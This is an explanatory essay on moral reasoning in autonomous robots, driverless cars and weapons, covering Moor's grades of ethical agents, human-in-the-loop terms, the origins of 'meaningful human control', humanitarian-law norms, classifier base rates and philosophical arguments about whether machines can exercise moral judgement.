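# Moral Reasoning in Autonomous Robots, Vehicles and Weapons, and Meaningful Human Control

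## Robots, vehicles and weapons that act on their own sensors

An embodied autonomous system is a machine with a body that senses its surroundings and acts on them without a human choosing each action. Examples include driverless cars, robot vacuum cleaners, many warehouse robots, some care robots and some weapons. These machines can hurt people, and they often act in situations where a human would have to make a moral judgement, such as whether to brake for a shape in the road, stop a confused patient from leaving the house, or fire a weapon.

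Researchers in machine ethics, a field between philosophy and computer science, study whether a machine could make such judgements and how engineers might build that ability. Others, mostly lawyers, philosophers and diplomats, study which decisions and responsibilities people must keep. Their central term is "meaningful human control", which means enough human control that people, not machines, make the morally important decisions about a system's actions and answer for them.

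Küçükuncular (2026) argues in *Robots and AI are not one moral category* that robotics is the engineering of machines that sense and act in the physical world, whereas artificial intelligence (AI) is a family of computing techniques that may be used inside a robot or have no body at all. A program that ranks job applicants does harm through information and access. Even a robot with quite simple software can collide with people, block their way or hold them, and its failures can cause immediate injury. Küçükuncular concludes that reviewers of robots need extra evidence on mechanical reliability, safe stopping, and whether a human could override the machine in practice.

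A loitering munition is a small armed aircraft that circles over an area until its sensors detect something that matches a stored target description, then dives into the target. Israel's Harpy is one example. Its maker describes it as fully autonomous, and Israel has exported it to five countries, according to the US Congressional Research Service.

A driverless taxi carrying passengers through city traffic has to brake, steer and give way among pedestrians and cyclists who have not chosen to use it.

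A home-care robot fetches things for an old or disabled person, helps them stand up and reminds them to take their medicine. It works in a private house, physically close to someone who may be frail and may not always want its help.

### Sensing, estimating, choosing, acting

All three kinds of machine repeat the same cycle, usually many times a second. Cameras, radar, microphones or touch sensors measure the surroundings. Software uses the measurements to estimate what is there, for instance that an object 20 metres ahead has a 0.9 probability of being a pedestrian and is moving from left to right. A planner then compares the movements the machine could make and chooses the one that scores best under rules and weights that engineers wrote or that training produced. Motors, brakes or a trigger carry out the choice, and the sensors measure the changed surroundings.

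Mistakes early in the cycle affect every later step. If the system's estimate lists a crouching child as a plastic bag, the planner may not apply any of its rules about children, however good they are.

The cycle is also fast, which is the practical reason for leaving humans out of it. A taxi at 50 kilometres an hour covers about 14 metres each second, so if a remote helper needs two seconds to look at a picture and answer, the taxi travels about 28 metres in that time.

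*Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (Firlej and Taeihagh, 2020) describes one way to measure a machine's autonomy, which is to ask how much it depends on humans at each stage of what military writers call the observe-orient-decide-act loop. The answer can differ from one function to the next. A precision-guided munition moves and triggers itself, but a person has picked the target. The SGR-1, a sentry gun that South Korea installed for testing on its border with North Korea, finds people by itself, but a soldier controls the trigger. Calling either weapon "autonomous" without naming the function gives a reviewer very little information.

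The roboticist Noel Sharkey, quoted in Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012), distinguished automatic robots from autonomous ones. An automatic robot, such as an arm that paints cars, carries out a fixed sequence in a structured place. An autonomous robot also follows a program, but it works in open surroundings and uses sensor readings to adjust its movements. Autonomy in this sense has nothing to do with free will. Human Rights Watch classed the Phalanx, a ship's gun that searches for, tracks and fires at incoming missiles, as automatic. Firlej and Taeihagh find little agreement on how to separate the two categories and place many machines along a spectrum.

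When a machine chooses an action, it can use only its latest sensor readings, its maps, the instructions in its memory and any radio messages that have already arrived. Its maps may be out of date. A munition may carry a good description of a missile launcher but have no data on whether the crew is trying to surrender. A care robot's camera may show a woman lying on the kitchen floor when the robot has no record that her physiotherapist told her to do floor exercises. People can compensate in advance by limiting where, when and in what conditions the machine runs. Car makers call these stated limits the operational design domain.

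### Four grades of ethical machine

The philosopher James Moor, in *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots*, sorted machines by how much ethics is involved in what they do. He used "agent" to mean anything that acts.

An ethical-impact agent is any machine whose actions have good or bad consequences for people, intended or not. Moor's simplest example is a digital watch that helps its owner get to appointments on time. Another is the robot camel jockeys of Qatar, which reduced the exploitation of children as riders.

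An implicit ethical agent has ethical considerations, usually about safety, built into its design. Examples include cockpit devices that warn pilots they are approaching the ground, and cash machines, which must pay out the right amount. Vices can also be built in, as in Moor's example of a computer that a virus has set up to send spam.

An explicit ethical agent can identify the ethically relevant information in a variety of situations, work out what to do, and reasonably resolve conflicts between principles. Moor had to use a fictional example, Isaac Asimov's robots, which consult three built-in laws before they act.

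A full ethical agent makes the same kinds of judgement and also has consciousness, free will and intentionality (its thoughts are about something). Normal adult humans are the standard example. Only full ethical agents come close to what philosophers usually mean by a moral agent, a being that can act for moral reasons and bear responsibility for what it does.

On this scale, a driverless taxi that keeps a fixed distance from cyclists is an implicit agent. It would be closer to an explicit agent if it could work out that it should cross a solid line to give a wobbling child more room, and why. Moor's *Taking the Intentional Stance Toward Robot Ethics* (2007) allows that one machine can belong to several grades and that implicit and explicit agents may differ only in degree. It also requires an explicit agent to have general ethical principles, or at least to act as if it had them. Moor's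 2009 article omits the second option. The difference matters because a robot could act as if it had principles and still lack normative understanding, a grasp of what ought to be done and why.

Moor advised engineers to aim for explicit agents, since full agency was too ambitious for the time being and implicit agency too modest. But he did not think a robot should make a decision just because it was competent to do so. For example, a robot might be able to choose a woman's next meal, but she might have good reason to want to choose it herself.

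### In, on and out of the loop

Another set of terms describes the human's role in the cycle of sensing and acting. Human Rights Watch used these terms to classify robotic weapons by whether a human must command their actions, can override them, or plays no part. The same terms also apply to civilian machines.

| Position of the human | What the human does | A weapon | A civilian machine |
|---|---|---|---|
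| In the loop | Gives a command before the machine acts | A sentry gun that needs a soldier's order to fire | A care robot that waits for a nurse's approval before it hands over a drug |
| On the loop | Watches, and can override | A base-defence gun that fires unless its operator stops it | A self-driving test car with a safety driver |
| Out of the loop | Nothing, once the machine is running | A loitering munition that finds and attacks its own target | A robot vacuum cleaner in an empty flat |

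Some machines fit more than one row of the table. Human Rights Watch reported that South Korea's sentry gun could not fire without a human command, but an engineering journal had found that it also had an automatic mode, so changing a setting could take the soldier out of the loop. Accounts of C-RAM, a gun that shoots down rockets and mortar rounds over American bases, also differ. A US Army publication described a human operator who certifies the target, while Peter W. Singer, who writes on robotic warfare, described an operator who had only a veto and half a second to use it.

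Official American terms add some confusion. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024) matches "in the loop" to the Pentagon's "semi-autonomous" weapons, "on the loop" to "human-supervised" ones, and "out of the loop" to weapons that can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. But the Pentagon's term "autonomous weapon system" also covers human-supervised weapons, as Human Rights Watch (2013) pointed out. Human Rights Watch itself calls a weapon "fully autonomous" even with a human on the loop if the supervision is too limited to matter. People who agree about what existing weapons can do may therefore still disagree about whether fully autonomous weapons exist.

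Governments want different levels of human control over different machines. In the United States, Firlej and Taeihagh found, the Department of Defense wrote human judgement into its policy on autonomous weapons, while the Department of Transportation's 2018 guidance stopped treating human control of a vehicle as necessary. Some states still required safety drivers. They describe a weapons debate shaped largely by fear of losing control over life and death, while the hope of doing without a driver shapes the debate about cars.

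### What people mean by an "ethical" robot

Someone who calls a robot ethical may be referring to its reasoning, as Moor's grades do, to the people around it, as the loop terms do, or to something else. Küçükuncular distinguishes between the quality of the system's reasoning, its behaviour in context, and the governance around it, meaning how people have arranged responsibility and oversight.

A care robot that reminds a man to take his tablets reasons well if it weighs his refusal sensibly against the risk to his health. Its behaviour in context is what happens in the house over the months, such as whether he takes the tablets, whether the robot knocks him over, and whether he gives in because it is standing in the doorway. Governance covers who set the reminder rule, who receives the alert when he refuses, who can switch the robot off, and who is responsible if he is harmed.

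Any one of these can fail without the others failing. A robot might explain admirably why patients should be free to refuse, and then crush a hand because a pressure sensor has broken. Neither a grade on Moor's scale nor a label such as "on the loop" would reveal that fault; someone has to test the machine where it will work. Küçükuncular's article is an opinion piece and reports no experiment, but it has a practical use for reviewers. When a maker describes a product as ethical, the reviewer can ask which of the three the maker has evidence for.

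### Where "meaningful human control" came from

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from the dispute over weapons. In November 2012, Human Rights Watch and a Harvard law clinic published *Losing Humanity*, which called for a ban on fully autonomous weapons. Two days later, the US Department of Defense issued *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), or Directive 3000.09, which requires designers to build such weapons so that the people in charge of them can apply "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Firlej and Taeihagh call it arguably the first official reference to human control, although the department deliberately chose the word "judgment" because American officials thought "control" was misleading. They argued that an operator who approves each strike by reflexively pressing a button has plenty of control but exercises hardly any judgment. The American wording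 also does not require a human in the loop. The Congressional Research Service (2026) explains that a person must assess the operational environment and decide to deploy the weapon, which may then operate autonomously.

The adjective "meaningful" appeared a few months later in *Killer Robots* (2013), a paper on British policy by Article 36, a British group that campaigns against harm from weapons. A minister had assured parliament that "the operation of weapons systems will always be under human control". But Ministry of Defence doctrine described a drone that would fire "based solely on its own sensors" as only a small technical step away, and legal if the system assessed the law's principles properly. Article 36 replied that nobody expected even a fully autonomous weapon to operate without a human setting some parameters of its mission, and that this was clearly not enough. The minister's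 promise would rule out very little if such a weapon could count as being under human control.

Article 36 therefore asked for meaningful human control over individual attacks, and listed minimum requirements. The people responsible need adequate information about the target area, why each target was suggested, and the likely effects of the weapon. A human has to start the attack by a positive action. Those who assess the information and carry out the attack must be accountable for the outcome. In the group's view, control would stop being meaningful if one activation led to several attacks that each needed a new judgment about the target and context.

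By November 2013, Article 36 was asking diplomats in Geneva at what point human control over a weapon ceases to be meaningful, in its *Memorandum for delegates to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW)* (2013). The phrase "meaningful human control" became common before any answer did. UNIDIR, the United Nations' disarmament research institute, observed that people were repeating it without the words "over individual attacks", so it could refer to control over the weapon, its critical functions or each attack. Philosophers have since proposed two conditions for meaningful human control, tracking and tracing, that apply to cars as well as weapons. The Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026) records that several states have pressed in Geneva for "context-appropriate human judgment and control" instead.

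People who design, approve or judge these machines face the open questions in roughly this order. The first is which moral judgements an action requires, and which of the facts behind them sensors can supply. The second is whether a machine can understand the norms it acts on or only conform to them. The third is how far engineers get by programming moral rules into robots, and how robots behave when a vision-language-action model, a neural network that turns camera images and instructions into robot movements, controls them. The fourth is what a human supervisor can add and when the result counts as meaningful control, starting with cars and other civilian robots. For weapons, the question of whether anyone may give a machine the decision to kill at all comes before the legal question of how to keep such a weapon under human control. A reviewer can say which judgements people can delegate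 now, and which they cannot yet, only after working through these questions.

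## Listing the moral judgements an action requires and the facts sensors can supply

A reviewer can start with one action the machine can perform, such as firing at a person or lifting a patient, and list every norm that applies to it. For each norm, the reviewer lists the facts needed to apply it and notes whether the machine's sensors can detect each one. If they cannot, the list should name the person or database that could supply the fact in time. For example, a driverless taxi must give way to people at a crossing. Applying this norm depends partly on whether a pedestrian at the kerb intends to cross, which the taxi's cameras cannot detect, although they can measure the pedestrian's position and speed.

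Weapons are a good worked example because international humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, already sets out many of the norms. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025), a study of language models as military decision-makers, summarises the main ones. Distinction limits attacks to legitimate military targets. Proportionality requires attackers to weigh the expected civilian harm against the military advantage before attacking, and precaution requires them to reduce harm as they plan and carry out the attack. These duties bind only human decision-makers, so the list covers what a commander must establish, with or without the machine's help.

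The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) is a humanitarian organisation that promotes respect for this law. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) explains that autonomy makes the commander's task harder because whoever activates an autonomous weapon does not know exactly whom or what it will strike, or when and where. The commander therefore has to judge in advance every strike that could occur across the whole area while the weapon is active.

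### Distinction

Under the principle of distinction, the parties to a conflict must always distinguish combatants from civilians and may aim attacks only at combatants. Civilians lose this protection only while they take a direct part in hostilities. *Direct Causation in International Humanitarian Law* (2026) defines hostilities as the parties' collective use of means and methods of injuring the enemy, and direct participation as an individual's specific involvement in those acts. The list therefore needs entries for both status (does this person belong to the enemy's forces?) and conduct (what is this civilian doing now?).

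Judging a person's conduct is already complicated. Asaro (2012), in *On banning autonomous weapon systems*, describes the ICRC's guidelines, which set three requirements for direct participation in hostilities. The act must be likely to damage a party's military operations or capacity, or to kill or injure people or destroy things that the law protects. It must be expected to cause that harm in a single causal step, or be an integral part of a military operation that does. The person must also intend the act to support one side against the other, which excludes self-defence against unlawful violence and fights among civilians.

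Two people can make the same movements and have different legal protection. The ICRC gives the example of a civilian who steals weapons from a military base. If he wants to profit from them, he keeps his protection from attack. If he is taking them to help the enemy, he is a lawful target for as long as he is doing so. An overhead camera would record the same footage in both cases. Where there is doubt, the law presumes that a person is a civilian.

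Combatants can also become protected, sometimes within seconds, by surrendering or because wounds or sickness have left them defenceless. There is no single agreed way to surrender. According to the ICRC, Belgium and France take a white flag to mean surrender, while Canada and the United States take it to mean a wish to negotiate. A soldier laying down a rifle before he raises his hands may look to a sensor much like one about to shoulder it. A wounded soldier may lie unconscious, wave incoherently in pain or move towards the enemy line to get medical care.

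*Twenty Seconds to Comply* (Sparrow 2015) analyses surrender as a set of intentions. Soldiers who surrender intend to stop fighting and put themselves under the enemy's control. They also intend to signal this so clearly that missing it would be negligent or unreasonable. Soldiers can feign these intentions, though the law forbids it. If a weapon spared everyone with raised hands, its targets could raise theirs whenever it appeared and resume fighting once it had gone. Sparrow sees no reason in principle why a machine could not recognise surrender, since humans can, but he expected the task to remain difficult for perhaps several decades.

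The list also needs entries for objects. An object is a military objective only if it makes an effective contribution to military action and its destruction, capture or neutralisation would bring a definite military advantage at the time. Tanks, warships and military radars generally qualify by their nature. A hotel may qualify while troops are staying in it, and a bridge may qualify when enemy forces are about to cross it.

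The list needs to include moral norms that the law does not supply. In *Normative Epistemology for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, Devitt (2021) retells a story from Paul Scharre, who served in a sniper team in Afghanistan. A little girl herding goats circled the team and reported its position to the Taliban by radio. The soldiers did not shoot her, although a weapon programmed to kill might have shot her legally. Sensors could have picked up her path and her radio signal. The soldiers also knew that shooting her would be wrong, and a list of purely legal norms could leave out that judgement.

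### Proportionality and precautions

An attack is disproportionate if the civilian harm the attackers should expect is excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage they anticipate. Sensors can supply some of the facts needed to estimate the civilian harm. A camera can count the people in a street, though not those in the cellars underneath. The ICRC also includes indirect harm, however distant or delayed, if it is reasonably foreseeable. The harm from bombing an electrical substation could therefore include deaths days later in a hospital without power.

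The military advantage of a strike depends on a plan that the weapon's sensors cannot detect. The ICRC imagines loitering munitions that attack enemy radars as part of a larger air assault on an air-defence system. The planners may take into account what each strike contributes to the whole assault. Destroying a radar may bring a great advantage just before friendly aircraft fly past it and very little a day later, but the munition would receive the same signal in either case. Officers could load the plan into the munition's memory, but they might change the plan after launch.

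Sharkey (2012), in *The evitability of autonomous robot warfare*, separates an easy proportionality problem from a hard one. The easy problem is choosing and aiming a munition to reduce incidental damage, and the US military already had software for this, known as "bugsplat". In Sharkey's example, 200 children are in a school near the target, and good software might reduce the deaths from 200 to 50. The hard problem is deciding whether to strike there at all. A blast model can estimate the number of deaths, but someone still has to judge whether that number is excessive relative to the military advantage.

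The rule on precautions requires the people who plan and carry out an attack to do everything feasible to verify the target and limit civilian harm. They must also cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the civilian harm would be excessive. That duty continues after launch, so a person or system has to detect when circumstances change.

A machine can check a commander's assumptions only if someone has written them down. Software can compare "no civilians within 100 metres" with a camera image, but "the enemy still uses this warehouse" is much harder to check from the air. Devitt suggests that if a child walks into a targeted building after a weapon is on its way, it would be just for the weapon to abort. The ICRC's position implies that such a feature does not by itself fulfil the commander's duty. If another feasible weapon would let a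 person intervene, or leave time to warn civilians, the rules may require the commander to use that one.

### A care robot's list

Designers of care robots can draw up the same kind of list, although they have no equivalent of the battlefield rules to start from. Suppose a robot helps an old man undress and get into the bath.

His consent depends on whether he agrees, whether he understands what he is agreeing to and, if he has dementia, who may decide for him. A microphone can pick up the word "yes" but cannot establish that his daughter has legal authority over his care, although a nurse could enter that in the robot's records.

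The man's privacy depends on who can see the robot's camera images and whether he knows they can see them. Switching the camera off is not a simple solution, because the robot may need it to avoid dropping him.

Distress often has physical signs, such as a cry, a faster pulse or a stiff arm. Cold water can produce the same signs, and some people go quiet when they are frightened.

### Sorting the facts

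The reviewer can check the entries more easily after sorting them by the kind of fact involved. Sensors measure physical facts such as position, shape, heat and speed. Darkness, weather and enemy deception can affect a weapon's sensors, and the ICRC expects users to know how.

Social and institutional facts exist because people have arranged or recognised something. For example, a building is a hospital, or a ceasefire began at noon. Sensors can detect markers of these facts, such as a uniform or a painted emblem, and a message or database can supply others. Markers can be missing, false or out of date. A driverless car's camera can detect a police car parked across two lanes, but it can't detect the officer's decision to close the road, which is an institutional fact.

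People infer intentions and other states of mind from behaviour and its setting. Sensors can record the behaviour but often only part of the setting.

| Norm | Fact it turns on | Kind of fact | What sensors can supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack only enemy fighters | Whether the man belongs to the enemy's forces | Institutional | A uniform or weapon, if visible |
| Spare civilians who take no direct part | Why he is carrying weapons out of a base | Intention | The man, the crate and his route |
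| Spare those who surrender | Whether he means to stop fighting | Intention | Posture, a dropped weapon |
| Spare the wounded | Whether his injuries have left him defenceless | Mostly physical | Stillness, body heat, visible wounds |
| Avoid excessive civilian harm | How many civilians are in range | Physical and institutional | People in the open, but not their status |
| Avoid excessive civilian harm | What the strike adds to the wider plan | Institutional and intention | Almost nothing |
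| Get consent before a bath | Whether the patient understands and agrees | State of mind | Words and gestures |
| Protect the patient's privacy | Who may see the images | Institutional | Almost nothing; the robot needs a record |

A machine may be unable to apply a norm even if the last column has an entry for it. For example, even if a munition could count the people in a square perfectly, the count would not settle whether their deaths would be excessive. Whether anyone can state that judgement as rules is a separate question.

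### What a 95% classifier gets wrong

When a fact seems detectable, the reviewer needs the detector's error rates and the base rate, meaning how common the thing is among the people the machine will observe. In a hypothetical village of 200 adults, 10 are fighters. A classifier that flags 95% of fighters and 5% of civilians would flag, on average, 9.5 fighters (95% of 10) and 9.5 civilians (5% of 190), so half of the people it flags would be civilians.

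*The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* (2025) gives the general formula. If π is the base rate, s the share of real targets that the system flags and q the share of innocent people it flags, then

probability that a flagged person is a target = sπ / (sπ + q(1 − π)).

In the village, sπ is 0.95 × 0.05 and q(1 − π) is 0.05 × 0.95. Both come to 0.0475, so the probability is 0.5.

The share of the classifier's flags that are correct depends on the proportion of fighters in the population. With 100 fighters among 200 adults, it would flag 95 fighters and 5 civilians, so 95% of its flags would be correct. With only 2 fighters among 200 adults, it would flag about 1.9 fighters and 9.9 civilians, so only 16% would be correct. A maker who tested it on equal numbers of fighters and civilians could truthfully report that 95% of its flags were correct, but an officer who relied on that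 figure in the village would greatly overestimate the chance that a flagged person was a fighter.

*The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (2026), which examines tools that predict violent re-arrest, uses the ratio s/q, which is how many times more likely a tool is to flag a real case than a false one. In the village, the ratio is 19. For nine in ten of the flags there to be right, it would have to be 171, and a classifier that still caught 95% of the fighters could then wrongly flag only about one of the 190 civilians. At a base rate of 1%, a tool needs a ratio of at least 99 to be right half the time. The paper estimates a ratio of 4.3 for COMPAS, a risk-scoring tool, in data from Broward County. Predicting a crime is a different task from recognising a fighter, so that figure does not set a limit for weapons, but it does show that 99 is a demanding requirement.

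False flags can also accumulate over time. If the weapon scanned everyone ten times, its errors were independent and one flag was enough to trigger a strike, it would flag about 40% of the civilians at least once. In practice the errors might not be independent, since the classifier might flag the same man every day because he always carries a long tool.

### The argument from missing discrimination

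Many critics of autonomous weapons argue that machines cannot draw the distinctions the law requires. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) classifies this as a factual objection about near-future robots. It is separate from the objection that no machine, however advanced, should control life and death, and from the worry that nobody could be held responsible. Because the objection is factual, technical progress can weaken it. *Warfare* (2026) still makes it, arguing that nobody could lawfully use an autonomous weapon unless the weapon could understand context and tell appropriate targets from inappropriate ones.

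Sharkey identified three missing components. Robots lacked sensors and vision software good enough to separate civilians from combatants. Programmers lacked a definition of "civilian" they could turn into code, since the 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions defines a civilian only as someone who is not a combatant. Robots also lacked the common sense and battlefield awareness to use better sensors if they had them.

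Asaro puts most weight on interpretation. In his view, distinction requires several layers of judgement about tactics, causes and someone's social and psychological situation, and the guidelines on direct participation help a moral agent work through them. They are not a "sorting rule" that places each person in one of two categories. Asaro also separates the empirical question of whether a machine could perform acceptably from the moral question of whether it ought to make such decisions at all, which better performance would not answer.

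Sharkey wrote in 2012 that sensors might identify something as a human but reveal little else. That is now out of date, because driverless taxis routinely identify pedestrians and cyclists and track their movements. Better sensors answer part of his case, but they mostly supply more physical facts, and a sharper image of the man with the crate would still not show why he took it.

Data links can supply some facts that a weapon's own sensors miss. Asaro notes that an autonomous weapon system may be spread across a surveillance drone, a distant computer and a missile somewhere else. Devitt argues that systems may eventually reason through many aspects of distinction and proportionality faster and more thoroughly than a person, and that this advantage in knowledge is a reason to consider using them. She describes a drone that normally identifies targets using its own camera, a human operator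 and outside intelligence, but may have to withdraw if it loses its data links and has only the camera.

The village example shows how much confirmation could help. Suppose the weapon flags someone only when two separate sources do, each with the same 95% and 5% rates and with independent errors. It would flag an average of about nine fighters and 0.5 civilians, so 95% of its flags would be right. The gain disappears if the same thing, such as a farmer's rifle, fools both sources. An enemy can also corrupt a link. In another of Devitt's cases, a tank crew receives a false feed showing civilians in front of a building. The crew's belief is true only because civilians happen to be there.

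The most effective reply to the objection that autonomous weapons cannot tell military from civilian targets is to narrow the weapon's task. Sparrow accepts that existing systems can tell a tank from civilian cars, and that in submarine warfare there may be no civilian targets to confuse with the enemy. The ICRC similarly notes that a merchant ship is unlikely to trigger a weapon designed to detect the signature of a particular type of military submarine, whereas a weapon that targets utility trucks taken over by soldiers could easily hit similar trucks full of fleeing civilians. The objection is therefore strong against a weapon that targets people in a town, but much weaker against one that targets submarines in open water.

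Defenders of autonomous weapons point out that human soldiers often fail to recognise surrender, so a robot that recognised it as reliably would be no worse. Sparrow considers that standard disputable, because people might reasonably expect more of a robot. Whichever standard applies, a reviewer would need error rates for humans and machines on the same task in similar conditions.

### Signs of a bad list

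The most common fault to look for is replacing the norm with a proxy that is easy to measure. Sparrow suggests that software might identify enemy troops by looking for a human-sized heat source within half a metre of a radar reflection typical of a firearm. Sensors can measure both, but a farmer with a shotgun also fits this description, as does a soldier who has just dropped his rifle at his feet to surrender.

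The Harpy munition also relies on a proxy. Its stored description covers any radar that is not friendly, and Sharkey points out that it cannot tell a radar at an anti-aircraft station from one on the roof of a school. In a care robot, a tap on an "OK" button may have replaced consent. Reviewers can check for such proxies by asking the designers who would match the measurement and still be protected by the norm. If the designers cannot think of anyone, they probably have not looked hard enough.

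The wording of the entries may also reveal a fault. Sharkey borrows the term "wishful mnemonics" from the computer scientist Drew McDermott, who complained that researchers gave parts of their programs names such as "UNDERSTAND" and then misled themselves about what the programs did. McDermott proposed using a meaningless name such as "G0034" to see whether anyone would still be convinced. If an entry reads "hostile intent: detected by module 4", the reviewer should find out what module 4 measures, since it may be walking speed.

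A list can also be faulty because of what it omits. It may describe in detail what the weapon should hit but not what should make it stop. It may give one accuracy figure without a base rate, or rely on an intelligence report without saying when the report expires. It may also leave out where the training examples came from and who labelled them. Human Rights Watch warns that developers' biases, including their choice of training data, could influence a weapon's design and its later decisions. If the labellers treated every young man with a beard as a fighter, the classifier could score 95% against their labels and still be wrong about which men are fighters.

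## Deciding whether a machine can understand the norms it acts on

A driverless taxi can give way to pedestrians at every crossing without showing whether it understands why it should. It conforms to the norm, much as an automatic gate conforms to the rule that the park closes at dusk. Normative understanding would include some grasp of why pedestrians come first. The difference might show in a situation the engineers didn't plan for, such as a man kneeling in the road beside an injured cyclist, far from any crossing.

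Philosophers who doubt that machines could understand the norms they act on usually give one of four reasons: nobody can write moral judgement down as rules, machines do not act for moral reasons, machines feel nothing, or nobody can hold a machine accountable. A more hopeful argument starts from the fact that robots have bodies. These arguments require different evidence, so a test result that persuades one reviewer may not persuade another.

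### Codifiability

Moral judgement is codifiable if someone could state it fully as rules that a person without moral judgement could apply. In 2015 the philosophers Purves, Jenkins and Strawser built an objection to autonomous weapons on this idea:

1. A machine can exercise moral judgement only if moral judgement is codifiable, because engineers build machines by giving them step-by-step instructions.
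2. Moral judgement is not codifiable.
3. Therefore, no machine can exercise moral judgement.

They wanted an objection that better technology could not remove. If both premises are true, they are true of every future machine as well.

Distinguished philosophers have argued that moral judgement cannot be codified. John McDowell, following Aristotle, argued in 1979 that general statements about how to behave hold only for the most part, and that any code, however subtle, would seem wrong in some cases if applied mechanically. Jonathan Dancy goes further. His view, called particularism, is that moral judgement does not depend on general principles at all and has to fit the details of each case. On this view, the same fact can count for an action in one situation and against it in another. For example, a patient's request that a care robot leave the room is usually a reason to leave, but it is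 a reason to stay if he is asking because he means to swallow a whole bottle of tablets.

A programmer might respond by adding an exception, so that the machine leaves when asked unless the patient intends to harm himself. But another patient may want privacy to tell his doctor that he is stopping dialysis, a decision that will harm him but that he has every right to make. The programmer now needs an exception to the exception, and deciding which cases it should cover takes moral judgement.

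People who believe in moral principles can accept most of this. John Stuart Mill thought that nobody could frame rules of conduct that needed no exceptions. W. D. Ross believed in general duties, but he thought that a person facing several at once has to study the situation and form an opinion about which is the most pressing. The word "excessive" in the rule on proportionality in war leaves the same room for judgement.

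The claim about how engineers build machines is weaker. Purves and colleagues relied on Hubert Dreyfus, a critic of artificial intelligence who argued that a computer needs explicit instructions and so cannot reproduce people's tacit skills. But engineers train a neural network without writing down what it should conclude. Their procedure adjusts a very large set of numbers until the network's outputs match a collection of examples. If the examples were people's verdicts on thousands of situations in care homes, the network might give acceptable verdicts on new situations even though nobody could state the rule it used.

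A defender of the argument can reply that a trained network does follow a code, because it is a finite list of numbers and arithmetical steps that a clerk with no moral sense could work through on paper, given enough time. But if that counts as a code, the claim that moral judgement is not codifiable means that no calculation of any length could match it. McDowell's and Dancy's cases show only that the rules people can write in ordinary moral language eventually fail. The argument therefore does not prove that machines cannot judge, because it relies on a broad sense of "codifiable" for machines and a narrow one for morality.

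McDowell's point remains a good objection to rulebooks. It applies directly if a company claims that a care robot with 400 if-then rules can exercise moral judgement. With a learned system, the reviewer has to worry instead that training may have picked out a pattern that fits the examples but has little to do with the norm.

Purves and colleagues did not say exactly what moral judgement requires in place of rules, but they listed practical wisdom, conscious experience and reflective equilibrium as possibilities. In reflective equilibrium, a person compares verdicts on particular cases with general principles and revises either until they agree. They thought a computer was capable of none of these. Semler (2025), in *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, replies that a codifiability problem is a problem with how people program machines, and that a machine would not need to follow a moral rulebook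 to deliberate.

### Acting for the right reasons

Purves, Jenkins and Strawser also have an argument that applies even to a machine that always does the right thing:

1. A decision to kill is morally sound in every respect only if whoever makes it acts for the right reasons.
2. Acting for a reason requires a mental attitude, such as believing that something counts in favour of the action, and machines have no such attitudes.
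3. Therefore, a machine's decision to kill is always morally deficient in at least one respect, even when a good soldier would have made the same decision.

Purves and colleagues support the first premise with two imaginary soldiers. One is a sociopath who obeys the laws of war but is unmoved by the fact that his targets are human beings. The other is a racist who kills only lawful targets, but kills them out of hatred for their race. Many people would be uneasy about sending either man to war. Purves and colleagues think that a state with an army of autonomous weapons would resemble one that recruited sociopaths as a matter of policy. They also appeal to the just war tradition, in which Augustine and others required soldiers to have the right intention.

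They conclude that the missing reasons are a serious objection to such weapons, but one that other considerations could outweigh. They accept that machines might make fewer factual mistakes than soldiers, such as taking a farmer for a fighter, and fewer practical ones, such as firing too late.

Young (2022), in *Should autonomous weapons need a reason to kill?*, objects that real soldiers are not ideal. They are likely to act for the right reasons, but nobody can guarantee it, whereas an autonomous weapon cannot act for the wrong reasons. Young concludes that sending the weapon would be morally better. Only ideal soldiers would be preferable because of their reasons, and saving lives by using the weapons might outweigh even that preference.

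How convincing this is depends on how bad it is to kill for no reason of one's own. Suppose soldiers would carry out 100 lawful strikes, 90 for the right reasons and 10 out of hatred, while a weapon would carry out all 100 for no reason. If b is the moral badness of a hateful strike and n is that of a reasonless one, the soldiers' total is 10b and the weapon's is 100n, so the weapon does better only if b is more than ten times n. Someone who thinks n is zero will agree with Young, but someone who is disturbed by the sociopath will set n above zero and may put it quite close to b.

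Another reply is that the people who deploy a weapon have reasons, and the weapon carries them out. Young also considers this possibility and finds that it gives no grounds for preferring soldiers, even ideal ones. The reply is most convincing when the commander's reasons cover everything the weapon could hit. Arandjelović (2023), in *A case for "killer robots"*, quotes Burri's version, which holds that the weapon need not deliberate well about morality as long as a conscientious officer deploys it only where the officer can identify conditions that make the harm permissible. Sparrow's *Robots and respect* provisionally reaches a compatible conclusion. It holds that using such weapons against insurgents or infantry in cities is unlikely to be ethical for the foreseeable future, but that the usual criticisms do not rule out limited roles against particular kinds of target.

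The reply is less convincing when the weapon selects among people the commander knows nothing about. The commander may have had a good reason to attack fighters in a district but no reason to attack the particular person the weapon selected. Purves and colleagues similarly argue that an autonomous landmine, unlike an ordinary one, would choose its victims, and would do so without the right reasons. They concede that this objection has to be weighed against the benefit of a mine that could spare civilians.

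The philosopher MacIntosh, who defends "fire-and-forget" weapons, rejects the demand for human judgement at every step. MacIntosh cares about moral control, meaning that the right thing happens. So the disagreement is partly about what makes a killing wrong. A machine's lack of a reason for killing is a defect if the killer's attitude matters, but not if only the effects on people do.

The right-reasons argument may also apply to driverless cars, which occasionally have to swerve towards one person or another. Purves and colleagues hoped to avoid this result, but allowed that any sound objection to autonomous weapons might apply to other machines. They expected driverless cars to bring benefits by making fewer factual and practical mistakes. Since a car rarely has to decide who lives, its failure to act for the right reasons would usually matter little compared with the lives it saved. They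 added that a passenger gives up little freedom, because he chooses the destination and, in Google's test cars of the time, could take back control. The point about freedom does not cover pedestrians, who never agreed to anything, and companies that run driverless taxis do not let riders take control. The argument therefore applies to cars, but with much less weight than it has against weapons.

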